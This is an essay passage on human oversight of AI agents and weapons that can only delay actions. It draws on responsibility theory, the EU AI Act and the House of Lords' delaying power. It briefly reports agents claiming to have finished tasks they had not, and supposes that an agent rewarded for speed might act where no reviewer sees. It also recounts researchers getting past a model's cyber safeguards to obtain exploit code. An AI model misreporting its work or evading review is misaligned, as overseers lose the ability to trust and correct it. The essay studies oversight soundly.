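The munition breaks this order before any question of blame arises. If the operator's instructions allow her to cancel attacks but her button only interrupts them, her authority on paper exceeds her ability. The makers could fix this by letting an abort remove the lorry from the munition's targets. They could also relabel the button "delay" and hold her responsible only for the timing of attacks. Relabelling is accurate and easy, but it leaves open who is responsible for whether the attack happens at all. Someone must be, according to Cavalcante Siebert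 and colleagues, who hold that only humans can have responsibility and want a system's ability and authority traced to the people who design, operate and manage it.

For the same reason, they ask for explicit links in both directions between human decisions and a system's actions, which they admit may be more demanding than the original tracing condition. Whoever makes a morally significant decision about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and investigators should later be able to trace any outcome back to the decisions behind it. In the lorry's case, investigators should be able to identify both the operator and the people who decided that the munition would resume its search after an abort. A log that records only who pressed which button would identify only the operator.

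### Overseers who absorb the blame

Critics of human oversight argue that operators tend to take the blame for failures over which they had limited control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared the human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone. The crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, whereas the operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame when it fails. One of her examples is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. When Elish wrote, the safety driver faced possible charges of vehicular manslaughter.

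Her longest example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters, and maintenance workers had followed instructions to cut corners on valve tests. Newspapers nevertheless blamed "human error", and even the presidential commission, which described systemic problems, wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

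The operators at Three Mile Island did make the accident worse, as Elish accepts. They could have left the pumps running, but they lacked information. The operator above the road is right to doubt the match but lacks the power to prevent the strike. Elish's cases therefore support the charge about powerless overseers only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable, though, because the operator's abort button and job title would make it look to any outsider as if she could have prevented the strike.

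*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world that put people in this position, and sorted them by the principle they stress. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, fourteen emphasise human discretion and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green then compared the policies with research on how people perform as overseers, most of which is discouraging. Police in London, for instance, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. He concluded that such policies create a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies shift accountability onto lower-level operators.

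Most of Green's evidence is about people who were free to overrule an algorithm and did so badly or not at all, so it does not show what happens when people's objections are sound but ineffective. His criticism of appeals is more relevant. Many of the policies let a person ask for human review after an automated decision, but he points out that the harm may be done before the review is over. The munition's operator can act before the harm is done but, unlike the reviewer, cannot reverse the decision. Green also found that none of the seven documents on meaningful involvement defines it precisely, although they agree that reviewers must have the authority to override the algorithm. A veto that expires might pass as such authority if nobody checks how long it lasts.

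His remedy is to hold the institution accountable before it uses an algorithm. An agency would have to justify the use in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval. Under such a rule, the company in the database case would have to show that a refusal holds when the agent repeats the request, not just that an engineer is on duty.

European law divides the duties between organisations. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible. According to Universiteit Leiden (2026), Melanie Fink's chapter on the article organises the requirements around the overseer's authority, comprehension and working environment, and warns against assuming that a human in the loop automatically makes decisions safer or fairer. Deployers, the organisations that use a system, also have duties, and Laux and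 Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe responsibility for countering automation bias as asymmetrically divided. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an agent built on another firm's model brings in a third party. Article 14 also calls for a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state, but it does not specify how long the halt must last.

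### Control exercised in advance

If the immediate overseer has too little power to answer for the outcome, perhaps whoever set the terms on which the system acts is better placed to do so. Baum and colleagues developed this idea for AI agents. In their example, a research leader uses an AI agent as a secretary, and it handles dozens of messages an hour. Approving each one would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and occasionally checking the totals would miss what matters to her.

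Besides the declined meetings with students, they imagine the agent forwarding unpublished manuscripts. Each time there is a good reason, since a fellow researcher has asked for the paper and it is relevant. After half a dozen such messages, confidential work has circulated far more widely than the leader would allow. Being able to hold individual messages would not help her much, because no single message looks wrong. Her control has to come from the normative agenda she sets in advance.

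Baum and colleagues argue that the leader meets the obligations of her role by writing and maintaining the agenda, so she must answer for what happens under it. Answering for something, in their sense, means explaining and justifying it, which is different from being blameworthy. When a student complains about the declined meetings, the leader may reply that the agent ranked the requests correctly, or concede that the agenda was flawed but show that she could not reasonably have known. Blame is appropriate only if she can offer neither a justification nor an excuse. The student is entitled to a reply even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent declined the meetings.

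This answerability is strict, so it does not depend on fault. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer for a harm only if they had an opportunity, in the situation, to respond to the reasons against it, and nobody has that opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues adopt a reply by Maximilian Kiener, one of the paper's authors, who distinguishes an opportunity at the moment of action from an earlier opportunity to take precautions against harm of that type. The leader had the earlier opportunity each time she revised the agenda. Like the drunk driver, she had a choice at an earlier time, but the driver chose badly and she may have done everything right.

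Other people can be answerable too. If the leader forbade the agent to share manuscripts but it shared them because the software failed to apply her rule, the provider must answer for it. Baum and colleagues hold that responsibility is not a fixed quantity to divide up, so a leader and a provider can each be fully answerable for the same harm. That removes one motive for shifting responsibility onto the nearest operator, though an organisation that wanted to do so still could.

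In the lorry case, the proposal points to the commander who chose the target profile, the search area and what the munition does after an abort. The operator chose none of these. Extending the proposal to this case needs some caution, because Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single person supervising agents. They leave out deployments in which several people share oversight or the principal is an institution, as is true of most military units and companies.

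One objection is that agendas, inspection records and revision logs may only make it look as if somebody is in control. Baum and colleagues accept that their scheme is not immune to becoming "oversight theatre", but they argue that three of its features make the pretence easier to detect. A real agenda includes reasons and exceptions, unlike a checklist written for a regulator. Real inspection means comparing a whole series of actions with those reasons, not just storing records. And the leader remains answerable whether or not she completed the paperwork.

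The reply is modest, and it is fairly convincing for postponement-only oversight. An inspector who reads the munition's log as a series, instead of just counting successful holds, will see that the abort achieved nothing. But someone has to read the log that way, and Baum and colleagues concede that outsiders can contest a system's actions only if they have recognised standing and the resources to use it. They also concede that deployed agents do not yet appear to meet their requirements. One study they cite found that agents reported finishing tasks when they had not. They conclude that people should postpone deploying high-risk agents if those agents cannot meet the requirements.

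### What is left for the overseer

Baum and colleagues still have a use for a person who watches the system. The agenda's conditions for referring a matter back to a human may include great uncertainty in the agent, high stakes, or drift in the agent's behaviour over time. An overseer who can only postpone could help in these cases if her hold sends the case to somebody who can change the agenda.

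The change must also reach the system before the hold ends. Baum and colleagues require revisions to take effect on a timescale that matches inspection. The company has a day to add the seven-year rule before the agent asks again, but the commander has only twelve minutes to hear the operator's doubt, remove the lorry from the target list and get the update to the munition. If target lists change only between missions, the hold is useless because it ends before the list can be changed.

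The overseer can fairly be asked to answer for whether she held the action when there was reason to, whether she found out how long her hold would last, and whether she told someone who could change the design once she learned that the hold only delays the action. If she did these things, the tracing condition gives no reason to make her answer for the strike or the deletion itself. An engineer who types "refused" without giving a reason has done less than she could, because neither the next engineer nor the head of engineering can act on reasons she kept to herself.

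## The view that control needs the power to prevent

A simpler reason not to hold the operator accountable for the strike at 14:17 is that she could not have stopped it. On the prevention view, a person controls whether something happens only if she can prevent it. The operator did everything her job allowed and the munition still destroyed the lorry, so she never controlled whether the lorry survived.

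She lacked regulative control, which is the power to bring about either of two alternatives. A driver at a junction has regulative control over which way the car turns, because she can turn it left or right. Her passenger has none, even if he wants to go left and the car goes left. Guidance control, by contrast, depends only on how the actual turn came about.

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, quote a similar definition of control that Johannes Himmelreich wrote for military commanders. A commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur if she didn't. The operator controls whether the lorry is still intact at 14:10, because it will be if she orders an abort at 14:05 and won't be otherwise. But no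 order of hers would make the lorry survive the mission. The clause about similar situations keeps luck from counting as control. If the munition's engine happened to fail at 14:15, her abort would save the lorry, but on an ordinary flight it would not.

People apply this standard elsewhere without much thought. A tenant who can delay her eviction by a month through appeals, but can't prevent it, doesn't control whether she keeps her home, though the extra month may matter a great deal to her.

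### Fault and good advice

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen has defended a link between ability and blame for almost fifty years. His latest argument, in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (2025), starts from advice. If something is a person's fault, there is something she should have done and didn't. If she should have done it, "you should do it" would have been the right answer had she asked for advice. That answer would have been right only if she was able to do it. So nothing is a person's fault unless she was at some point able to act differently.

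The operator pressed abort and reported her doubt, as a good adviser would have told her to do. Telling her to save the lorry would have been useless. Since there is nothing else she should have done, the strike is not her fault.

The argument gives less support for excusing an operator who wanted the lorry destroyed and kept silent. She could and should have pressed the button. Van Inwagen's conclusion is about the ability to act differently, not the ability to change the result. It leaves open whether the loss of the lorry is her fault, so the prevention view needs a stronger principle to excuse her.

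### Events and states of affairs

Van Inwagen had proposed two such principles in "Ability and Responsibility" (1978):

- A person is responsible for a particular event only if she could have prevented that event.
- A person is responsible for a state of affairs only if she could have prevented it from obtaining.

Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *The Inevitable*, distinguish a particular event, which is a single occurrence with its own history, from a state of affairs, such as the fact that the munition destroys the lorry during the mission. They stipulate that a different causal path results in a different particular event but can lead to the same state of affairs.

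An overseer who can only delay an action may satisfy the principle for events but fail the one for states of affairs. The silent operator could have prevented the strike at 14:05, so she may be responsible for it. But she could not have prevented the munition from destroying the lorry at some point in the mission, so she is not responsible for the fact that it did. This assumes that a strike at 14:05 and a strike at 14:17 are two different events rather than one event that could happen at either time, a question for a later section.

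Neither principle requires the agent to keep the power until the final moment. Fischer's *Reply to van Inwagen* discusses a version for facts, under which the agent must "once" have been able to act so that the fact would not have obtained. In a case much like the drunk driver's, van Inwagen expects us to hold an ambulance driver responsible for going to the wrong address because the driver had chosen to take methamphetamine. Likewise, the commander could have kept the munition on the ground, even if he cannot recall it.

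### The assassin who needed no help

Both principles are related to the older principle of alternative possibilities, under which people are morally responsible for their actions only if they could have acted differently (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities*, 2020). Harry Frankfurt attacked this principle in 1969 with examples in which something guarantees a person's action without playing any part in it.

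In Fischer and Ravizza's version, Sam decides to murder the mayor after thinking it over calmly. Jack also wants the mayor dead and worries that Sam will waver, so he secretly puts a device in Sam's brain. If Sam shows any sign of backing out, Jack will use the device to make him shoot. Sam never wavers and shoots the mayor for his own reasons, so Jack never uses the device.

Sam could not have avoided shooting the mayor, yet he seems as guilty as he would be without the device. Fischer and Ravizza extend this verdict from Sam's act to its result. Had the device made Sam shoot, the shooting would have been a different event, but the mayor would still have been shot. Sam therefore could not have prevented the state of affairs that the mayor is shot. If he is responsible for it anyway, van Inwagen's principle for states of affairs is false.

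Van Inwagen's 2025 paper describes Henry, who has promised to feed a cat but leaves it to starve because he prefers to spend the week with the president at Camp David. In a second version, a neurosurgeon called Nellie stands ready to change Henry's mind if he decides to stay at home. He doesn't, so she never acts. Van Inwagen holds that her presence still makes "stay and feed the cat" the wrong advice, since Henry can no longer follow it. He also holds that nothing would be Henry's fault if Henry had never in his life been able to act otherwise.

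That is consistent, but it implies that Nellie's unused powers help excuse Henry. This is hard to believe, because he thinks and does exactly the same things in both stories and has never heard of her.

### Setting the unused backup aside

Inevitability may still matter to responsibility in some cases, despite Frankfurt's examples. Fischer and Ravizza also describe Joan, who learns that Elizabeth has launched a missile at Washington. Joan can deflect it onto a less populated part of the city but cannot keep it from hitting Washington. If she deflects it, she may be responsible for which district it hits, but surely not for the fact that it hits the city. The result is inevitable in both Sam's case and Joan's, but only Sam seems responsible for it.

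To explain the difference, Fischer and Ravizza look at the sequence that actually led to the result. It has two parts, the mechanism that produced the person's action and the process that ran from the action to the consequence. Suppose a person does A through a mechanism of type M, and A causes consequence C through a process of type P. The sequence is responsive if there is some other action, A*, that meets two conditions:

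1. In some possible scenario, a mechanism of type M operates, the person has reason to do A*, and she does A* for that reason.
2. If she did A*, a process of type P took place, and no triggering event occurred that did not actually occur, then C would not occur.

A triggering event is one that would start a causal chain leading to C. Jack's use of the device would be a triggering event, but it never happened. To apply the test, we therefore suppose that Sam holds his fire and Jack stays idle, in which case the mayor would live. Elizabeth's launch did happen, so we keep it fixed, and the missile hits Washington whatever Joan does.

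Both parts of the sequence must pass. Joan's deliberation responds to reasons, so she can be held responsible for deflecting the missile, but the link between her choice and the bombing of the city fails.

### Approving what would have happened anyway

Suppose the engineer approves the deletion of the customer database on Monday. If she had refused, the agent would have asked again on Tuesday and her colleague would have approved. She might say the records would have been lost either way.

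On Fischer and Ravizza's account, the approval a colleague would have given on Tuesday does not excuse the engineer. It is a triggering event that never occurred, so the test leaves it out. Without it, a refusal on Monday would have kept the agent waiting and the database would have survived. The engineer is therefore responsible for the company losing its records, not merely for its losing them on a Monday. The same applies if a superior would have overruled her, because the superior never had to.

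Two reviewers cannot escape responsibility by pointing to each other either. In another of Fischer and Ravizza's examples, two assassins acting independently shoot a president at the same instant, and either bullet would have killed her. If each assassin were excused because the other's bullet would have killed her anyway, nobody would be responsible for her death. Fischer and Ravizza hold that each is at least partly responsible, and suggest testing each person's contribution with the other's set aside.

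A timer gives the opposite result. Suppose the munition will attack when a ten-minute hold expires, and the operator presses "release" after three minutes. The strike would have followed without any new event, because the countdown had already started. As with Elizabeth's missile, there is no unused backup to leave out. The operator is responsible for the strike coming seven minutes early and for anything that depended on those minutes, including the death of the lorry's driver if he would have walked away in that time.

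The original case, in which the munition climbs away and searches again, falls between these two. If the operator lets the first attack go ahead, the later match at 14:17 never happens. Whether the test should leave that match out depends on whether it would have started a new chain of events or continued the one that began at launch. Fischer and Ravizza admit that what counts as starting a chain depends on context and on the purposes of whoever is asking. They say that a lightning bolt starts a house fire even though earlier weather produced the bolt, which favours treating the match as a new start. The comparison with a missile already in flight favours treating it as a continuation. The account works best where a second human decision comes between the refusal and the result, and is much less certain where a machine carries on without one.

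It also contains an awkward exemption, because Fischer and Ravizza exclude cases in which a person brings about a consequence solely because she believes she cannot prevent it. An engineer who approves the deletion only because "it will go through tomorrow anyway" seems to qualify. If every reviewer reasoned this way, none of them would be responsible for the loss, even though the records would have survived if they had all refused. An organisation would have good reason to reject that excuse, at least from reviewers who could have found out whether their refusals held.

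Unlike the engineer, the silent operator omits to act. Fischer's *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* discusses John, who sees a child struggling in the sea and doesn't bother to help. Unknown to him, sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. He may well be responsible for not trying, but he is not responsible for failing to save the child, since he could not have done so. By the same reasoning, the silent operator is responsible for not pressing the button and for her reasons, but not for failing to save a lorry she could not have saved.

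### When the overseer objects

Frankfurt's examples are about people who do what they want, as Sam does when he shoots. The corresponding overseer approves an action willingly, and the examples give good grounds for holding her responsible even if refusing would only have delayed it.

People set up oversight mainly for cases in which the overseer objects. An operator who presses abort is then like Sam if he had wavered and Jack had switched on the device. Nobody who accepts Frankfurt's argument thinks Sam would have been in control of the shooting in that case, since his reluctance would have prompted Jack to override it. So the examples give little support to the view that postponement-only oversight counts as control when it matters most.

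Frankfurt's examples also do not show that Sam controlled whether the mayor died. Fischer's early article *Responsibility and Control* (not the later book of the same title) treats the principle of alternative possibilities as the claim that responsibility requires control, and presents Frankfurt's examples as an attack on that claim. On this reading, Sam is responsible without being in control. Fischer and Ravizza later called what Sam does have "guidance control", but he still has no power over the result.

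Meaningful human control requires that people can both direct what a system does and answer for it. The prevention view demands too much as a theory of who must answer, because the willing engineer should answer for the lost records despite being unable to prevent the loss. Frankfurt's examples do not weaken the view as a theory of who directs the outcome.

### What the word "stop" requires

Four influential texts on human oversight seem to adopt the prevention view, though their wording differs in how much it demands of a stop.

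Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that the humans who share control with a weapon must fill three roles. As "accountability attractors", they secure the legal conditions for holding someone criminally responsible. As "moral agency enactors", they ensure that no machine takes the decisions that affect people's lives. As "fail-safe actors", they must prevent a malfunctioning weapon from directly attacking civilians or causing excessive collateral damage. This last role is needed because machines make mistakes people would easily avoid. In tests, image recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles.

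A temporary stop does not satisfy that wording, because the fail-safe actor has to prevent an outcome and the attack on a civilian lorry still takes place at 14:17. The stop would be enough only if someone corrected the faulty match before the munition resumed.

The US directive's wording is easier to satisfy. Amoroso and Tamburrini quote its requirement that operators of supervised weapons be able to "intervene and terminate engagements" before unacceptable levels of damage occur. The operator did terminate an engagement at 14:05, and a manufacturer could describe the attack at 14:17 as a separate engagement. The reference to unacceptable damage supports a stricter reading, since terminating one engagement achieves little if the next does the same damage, but it does not rule out the manufacturer's reading.

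Roff and Moyes list "timely human action and a capacity for timely intervention" among the elements of human control. They allow that "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days, and that another system or process may do the intervening. Taken alone, the phrase covers the operator's abort, because she intervened before the munition struck and the phrase does not specify how long the effect must last.

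Other parts of their paper are harder to reconcile with a stop that expires. They want a person to start the use of a technology while the information behind that decision is still relevant, but no person starts the attack at 14:17. They also say that if a user's goal changes, the system must adapt to the new goal and give the user assurance that it has. An operator who has decided that the munition should not attack the lorry gets neither the change nor the assurance.

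The most concrete requirement is the "stop" button or similar procedure in Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act. The people overseeing a high-risk AI system must, as appropriate and proportionate, be able to interrupt the system this way, and it must then "come to a halt in a safe state". The duty does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, amendments in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

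The Act excludes military systems, and deleting old records would not by itself make a coding agent high-risk, so a hiring system is a better example. Suppose one is about to send rejections to 200 applicants. A recruiter suspects an error and presses "stop". The system halts, but the next morning it restarts by itself and sends them. The company could argue that this is all the sentence requires, since an interruption need not be permanent.

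The recruiter's best reply relies on the word "safe". A system is hardly in a safe state if it will return to the disputed action without anyone deciding that it should, just as a lift is not safe if it stops with its doors open and moves off again when a timer runs out. She could add that point (d) of the same paragraph requires overseers to be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, and a pause does none of these. Her reading makes better sense of the article, but the drafters could have removed any doubt by requiring a stopped system to stay stopped until a person restarts it.

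### Control that ends at launch

Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, argues in *Ethics and Information Technology* that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even if nobody can guide or override it after launch, provided that its users set suitable limits beforehand. They can restrict its range and flying time, choose when and where to use it, and decide which sensor readings must agree before it attacks. He also argues that requiring direct control over every attack would be a disguised ban, and would rule out missile defences that few people object to.

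One of Wood's examples is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A competent user keeps it away from building sites. Wood holds that if she accepts a small remaining risk and the weapon hits a bulldozer, it was still under her control, as a grenade is under the control of the soldier who throws it. He calls such weapons "will-extending" because they carry out what a person has decided. He writes that choosing a risky tool shows only "that one does not control outcomes", not that one fails to control the tool.

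That concession leaves room for the prevention view, which is about outcomes. The two views also disagree less than they seem to, because Wood's user can change the settings or cancel the mission until launch. She was therefore once able to prevent the strike, which is all that van Inwagen's principles require. In the lorry case, Wood's argument implies that the commander would have control if he understood what the munition does after an abort, and that the operator's button would be optional.

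Amoroso and Tamburrini object to the Dutch government's similar view that humans exercise control over an attack when they plan it. Israel's Harpy NG can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radar, and in that time civilians may arrive or the enemy may move a radar next to a school. The state still has a duty of care towards those civilians, but its own people can no longer act on it. The operator's doubt about the lorry also arose only after launch.

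Wood's argument counts more strongly against a different assumption, that the power to prevent is sufficient for control. He warns that people who receive a machine's recommendation before forming their own view tend to defer to it, and he calls systems that encourage this "will-offloading". The engineer at an approval gate might have the power to refuse an action permanently, but if she approves whatever the agent proposes because she trusts it more than herself, then on Wood's account she isn't in control.

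## The view that a delay is worth what people can do with it

Suppose that at 14:11, while the munition was searching again, a patrol had driven past the lorry, seen the timber and radioed the commander, who recalled the munition. The operator's power would have been the same, but the lorry would have survived. On the instrumental view, a delay gives people control to the extent that new information, further thought or somebody with more authority can change the result before the delay ends. By that measure, twelve minutes in which a patrol can radio the commander may give people more control than a month in which nobody looks at the case.

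### Waiting before an irreversible step

Economists have worked out the most exact version of this idea. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness that can't be restored afterwards and whose value is still uncertain. A landowner who waits can learn more about that value before deciding whether to build. Waiting therefore has an extra value, which they called quasi-option value, and a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves it out. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

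Suppose that deleting the customer database would save the company £10,000 and that each day of waiting costs £1,000. There is a 5 per cent chance that the company will need the records, in which case losing them would cost £100,000.

| What the company does | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Never deletes the database | £0 |
| Deletes it today | £5,000 |
| Waits a day, learns nothing and deletes it | £4,000 |
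| Waits a day, learns whether it needs the records, then decides | £8,500 |

In the last row, the company saves £10,000 in 95 per cent of cases, keeps the records in the rest, and pays £1,000 to wait. The chance to learn raises the value of waiting from £4,000 to £8,500, so the quasi-option value is £4,500. Without learning, the company's best choice was to delete the database today, and waiting to learn is worth only £3,500 more than that. The £3,500 is the value of information in the decision as a whole, which Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed is distinct from quasi-option value.

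Irreversibility matters because it makes later information useless. If the company had a backup that it could restore for £2,000, it could delete the database today, learn later that it needed the records, and still recover them. Deleting today would then have an expected gain of £9,400, more than waiting. Dixit and Pindyck found that waiting has a similar value for investors who face uncertain and irreversible decisions. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses how the two ideas relate.

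All of these economists assume that whoever waits can decide not to go ahead, but an engineer who can only postpone an action doesn't have that choice. Unless somebody else can act on what she learns, her hold moves the company from the second row of the table to the third and costs it £1,000.

### What a five-hour hold catches

The table assumes that a day is certain to settle the question, which is generous. Suppose instead that the deletion is a mistake and that decisive evidence of this turns up at random, at a rate of 0.1 an hour, or once every ten hours on average. Perhaps a lawyer reads the log, or an auditor asks for an old invoice. The probability that nothing turns up in *t* hours is e^(−0.1*t*), so the probability that a five-hour hold catches the evidence is

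1 − e^(−0.1 × 5) = 1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 39%

Finding the evidence saves the records only if someone with authority then cancels the deletion. If that happens after half of such findings, the hold prevents the deletion about 20 per cent of the time. If nobody can cancel the deletion, the hold never prevents it, even when people find the evidence.

Doubling the hold to ten hours would raise the chance of prevention from 20 to about 32 per cent. Making sure that every finding leads to a cancellation would raise it to 39 per cent without lengthening the hold. If people act on only half of the findings, even an endless hold could not prevent more than half of the mistakes. If the head of engineering takes an hour to cancel, only evidence found in the first four hours helps, and the chance of prevention falls from 20 to about 16 per cent.

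At the same rate, the operator would catch the evidence within twelve minutes about 2 per cent of the time. But a commander can raise the rate greatly by sending a patrol to look at the lorry, and so can an engineer by ringing the legal department instead of waiting for a lawyer to read the log.

The main weakness of the example is that it assumes evidence arrives at a steady rate, which it seldom does. The seven-year rule is already law, so anyone who asks the right person can learn of it in five minutes, but if nobody asks, a week's delay may turn up nothing. A delay can also help without new facts, because a reviewer who was tired at the end of a shift may reason better in the morning.

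### What waiting costs

We can use the same figures to work out when a hold is worth having. There is a 5 per cent chance that the deletion is a mistake, a mistake costs the company £90,000 after the saving on storage, and a five-hour hold prevents about 20 per cent of mistakes. The hold therefore saves about £890 on average and costs about £210. Each further hour adds less protection than the one before, so after about 17 hours another hour costs more than it is worth, even though some mistakes would still be undetected.

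If the agent wanted to close a security hole that attackers were already using, each hour might cost £1,000, and the same five-hour hold would do far more harm than good. The argument from quasi-option value can even count against waiting. Arrow and Fisher's landowner keeps both options open by doing nothing, but a commander who waits for better information while a real launcher prepares to fire on a town may lose the chance to save the town.

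### A chamber that can only delay

Until 1911, the unelected British House of Lords could veto bills that the elected House of Commons had passed. The Parliament Act of that year left the Lords able only to delay most bills, by up to two years. The UK Parliament website puts the limit since 1949 at about one year, and Hansard Society's *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024) explains that the detailed conditions amount to a delay of at least 13 months across two parliamentary sessions. Bills that deal only with tax and spending can become law after a month. The Lords kept a full veto over a few matters, including any bill from the Commons to extend the life of a Parliament beyond five years.

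A power only to delay offers little protection against people who want to shorten the delay. According to UK Parliament, the Lords twice rejected the bill in 1948 that became the 1949 Act. The Commons used the 1911 Act to pass it over their objection. Opponents of the 2004 ban on hunting with dogs, which the Commons also passed without the Lords' consent, later challenged the validity of the 1949 Act in court and lost.

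The Commons has used this procedure for only seven Acts. *The fate of the assisted dying bill* (2026), by a public lawyer in LabourList, explains that it rarely needs to, because the Lords know they cannot block a bill in the end. The Hansard Society likewise thinks the Lords often back down in the first session, though nobody can say how often.

Governments back down as well. *A Stronger Second Chamber?* (Russell, 2010) draws on a study of 274 government defeats in the Lords between 1999 and 2006. The Commons accepted the Lords' position wholly or in substance in 40 per cent of cases, made minor concessions in 17 per cent, and rejected the position outright in 42 per cent. Russell writes that on small matters governments may concede "simply in order to avoid legislative delay". Since 1997, ministers have had to submit a written plan for getting each bill through the Lords, and those who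 cannot convince their colleagues that a measure will pass may never introduce it.

These figures overstate what delay alone achieves. Governments also conceded because the Lords had public opinion behind them, or because their own MPs might rebel. In 2008, for example, the government dropped its plan to hold terrorist suspects for 42 days without trial, which the Commons had passed by only nine votes. The Lords also have an absolute veto over bills that start in their own chamber, roughly a third of the total. The political scientist George Tsebelis would not normally count the Lords as an institutional veto player, because they cannot finally block most legislation. Russell replies that formal powers often work without being used, because governments change their plans in anticipation.

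That reply does not apply well to the munition. Ministers bargain because they have a crowded timetable and an election coming, so losing a year hurts them. The munition has only an hour of fuel, but nobody designed it to give up one target so that it could attack another sooner. An AI agent could be different if its developers rewarded it for finishing quickly. It might then propose a less destructive plan to avoid a hold, or find a way to act that no reviewer sees.

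The Lords' power also differs from a timer because a stalled bill does not go ahead if nobody acts. It dies at the end of the session, and a majority of MPs must pass it again before it can become law without the Lords' consent. In June 2025, the Commons voted by 314 to 291 for a bill to allow assisted dying for some terminally ill adults, according to DW. Peers proposed more than 1,200 amendments, and the bill ran out of time in April 2026. Bell reported in *Assisted dying bill heading back to Parliament* that another MP then announced an identical bill so that the Commons could override the Lords if necessary. On 11 September, MPs rejected the new bill by 286 votes to 270.

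Some MPs who had backed the first bill said they could not support the second, according to Christianity Daily's *UK MPs Reverse Course, Reject Assisted Suicide Bill*. So the delay gave them time to change their minds. It is less clear how far the peers' objections persuaded them, and 49 fewer MPs voted the second time.

The same case shows how much harm a delay can do. The Straits Times' *UK lawmakers throw out Bill to legalise assisted dying* quotes the campaign group Dignity in Dying, which called the result "a devastating setback for dying people". The bill would have applied to adults with less than six months to live, for whom a year's delay has the same effect as a refusal.

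### When events overtake a delay

The Government of Ireland Act 1914 would have given Ireland its own parliament under the Crown, known as Home Rule. The Lords opposed it, so the Commons used the 1911 Act to pass it without them. The king gave his assent on 18 September 1914, when Britain had been at war for six weeks. A second Act on the same day suspended Home Rule, and Parliament repealed the 1914 Act in 1920, before it had ever taken effect.

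If the Lords had passed the bill the first time, Home Rule might have begun before the war. Their delay may therefore have decided whether Home Rule happened at all. But they had no power over the outbreak of war, and Parliament as a whole suspended the Act. In peacetime, the same delay would probably have meant that an Irish parliament opened a year or two late.

This counts against any simple version of the instrumental view. A delay can change what happens without giving anyone control over it, much as a chance engine failure could save the lorry. For a delay to give control, someone must be able to use the time to recognise a reason to cancel and act on it, as the patrol and the commander could.

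### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government interrupted the release of an AI model, which later returned in a changed form. The AI company Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. A small group of trusted partners received Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

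Over the next two weeks, Anthropic and the government reviewed the evidence, and Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the model. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned worldwide on 1 July. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the arrangement a fragile truce.

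This was oversight of a company's release rather than of a single action by an AI system. The government's power was also not clearly limited to postponement, since nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the controls had an expiry date. The case is still useful because people used the time. The warning existed on the first day, and the suspension gave Anthropic and the government a chance to check it, and Anthropic a chance to build a remedy before the model returned.

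The value of the suspension is uncertain. It kept customers from using the model for more than two weeks, but Anthropic says that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the suspension removed little danger. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but the government published no finding to compare with it. Willison (2026) quotes the company's 12 June statement that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

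Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, points out that access returned in stages after the suspension and depended on evidence. He says current rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this. He surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none gave a complete account of matters such as when a system may start again. A developer has more reason to use a hold to fix a fault if the hold ends when somebody has shown that the fault is fixed, rather than on a set date.

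### Whose control it is

A critic could accept all of this and still deny that the operator has any control. If the commander recalls the munition, it is the commander who prevents the strike. The operator only delays the strike until the commander can act, and a strong headwind might cause the same delay.

The critic is right that the commander makes the final decision, but the commander could not have used his power to recall the munition if the first attack had been over before he heard about it. In the five-hour example, the chance of preventing the deletion is about 20 per cent with both a hold and someone who can cancel. If the deletion would happen at once without the hold, removing either one reduces that chance to zero. The control depends on what the two people can do together, so it would be wrong to credit all of it to the one who acts last.

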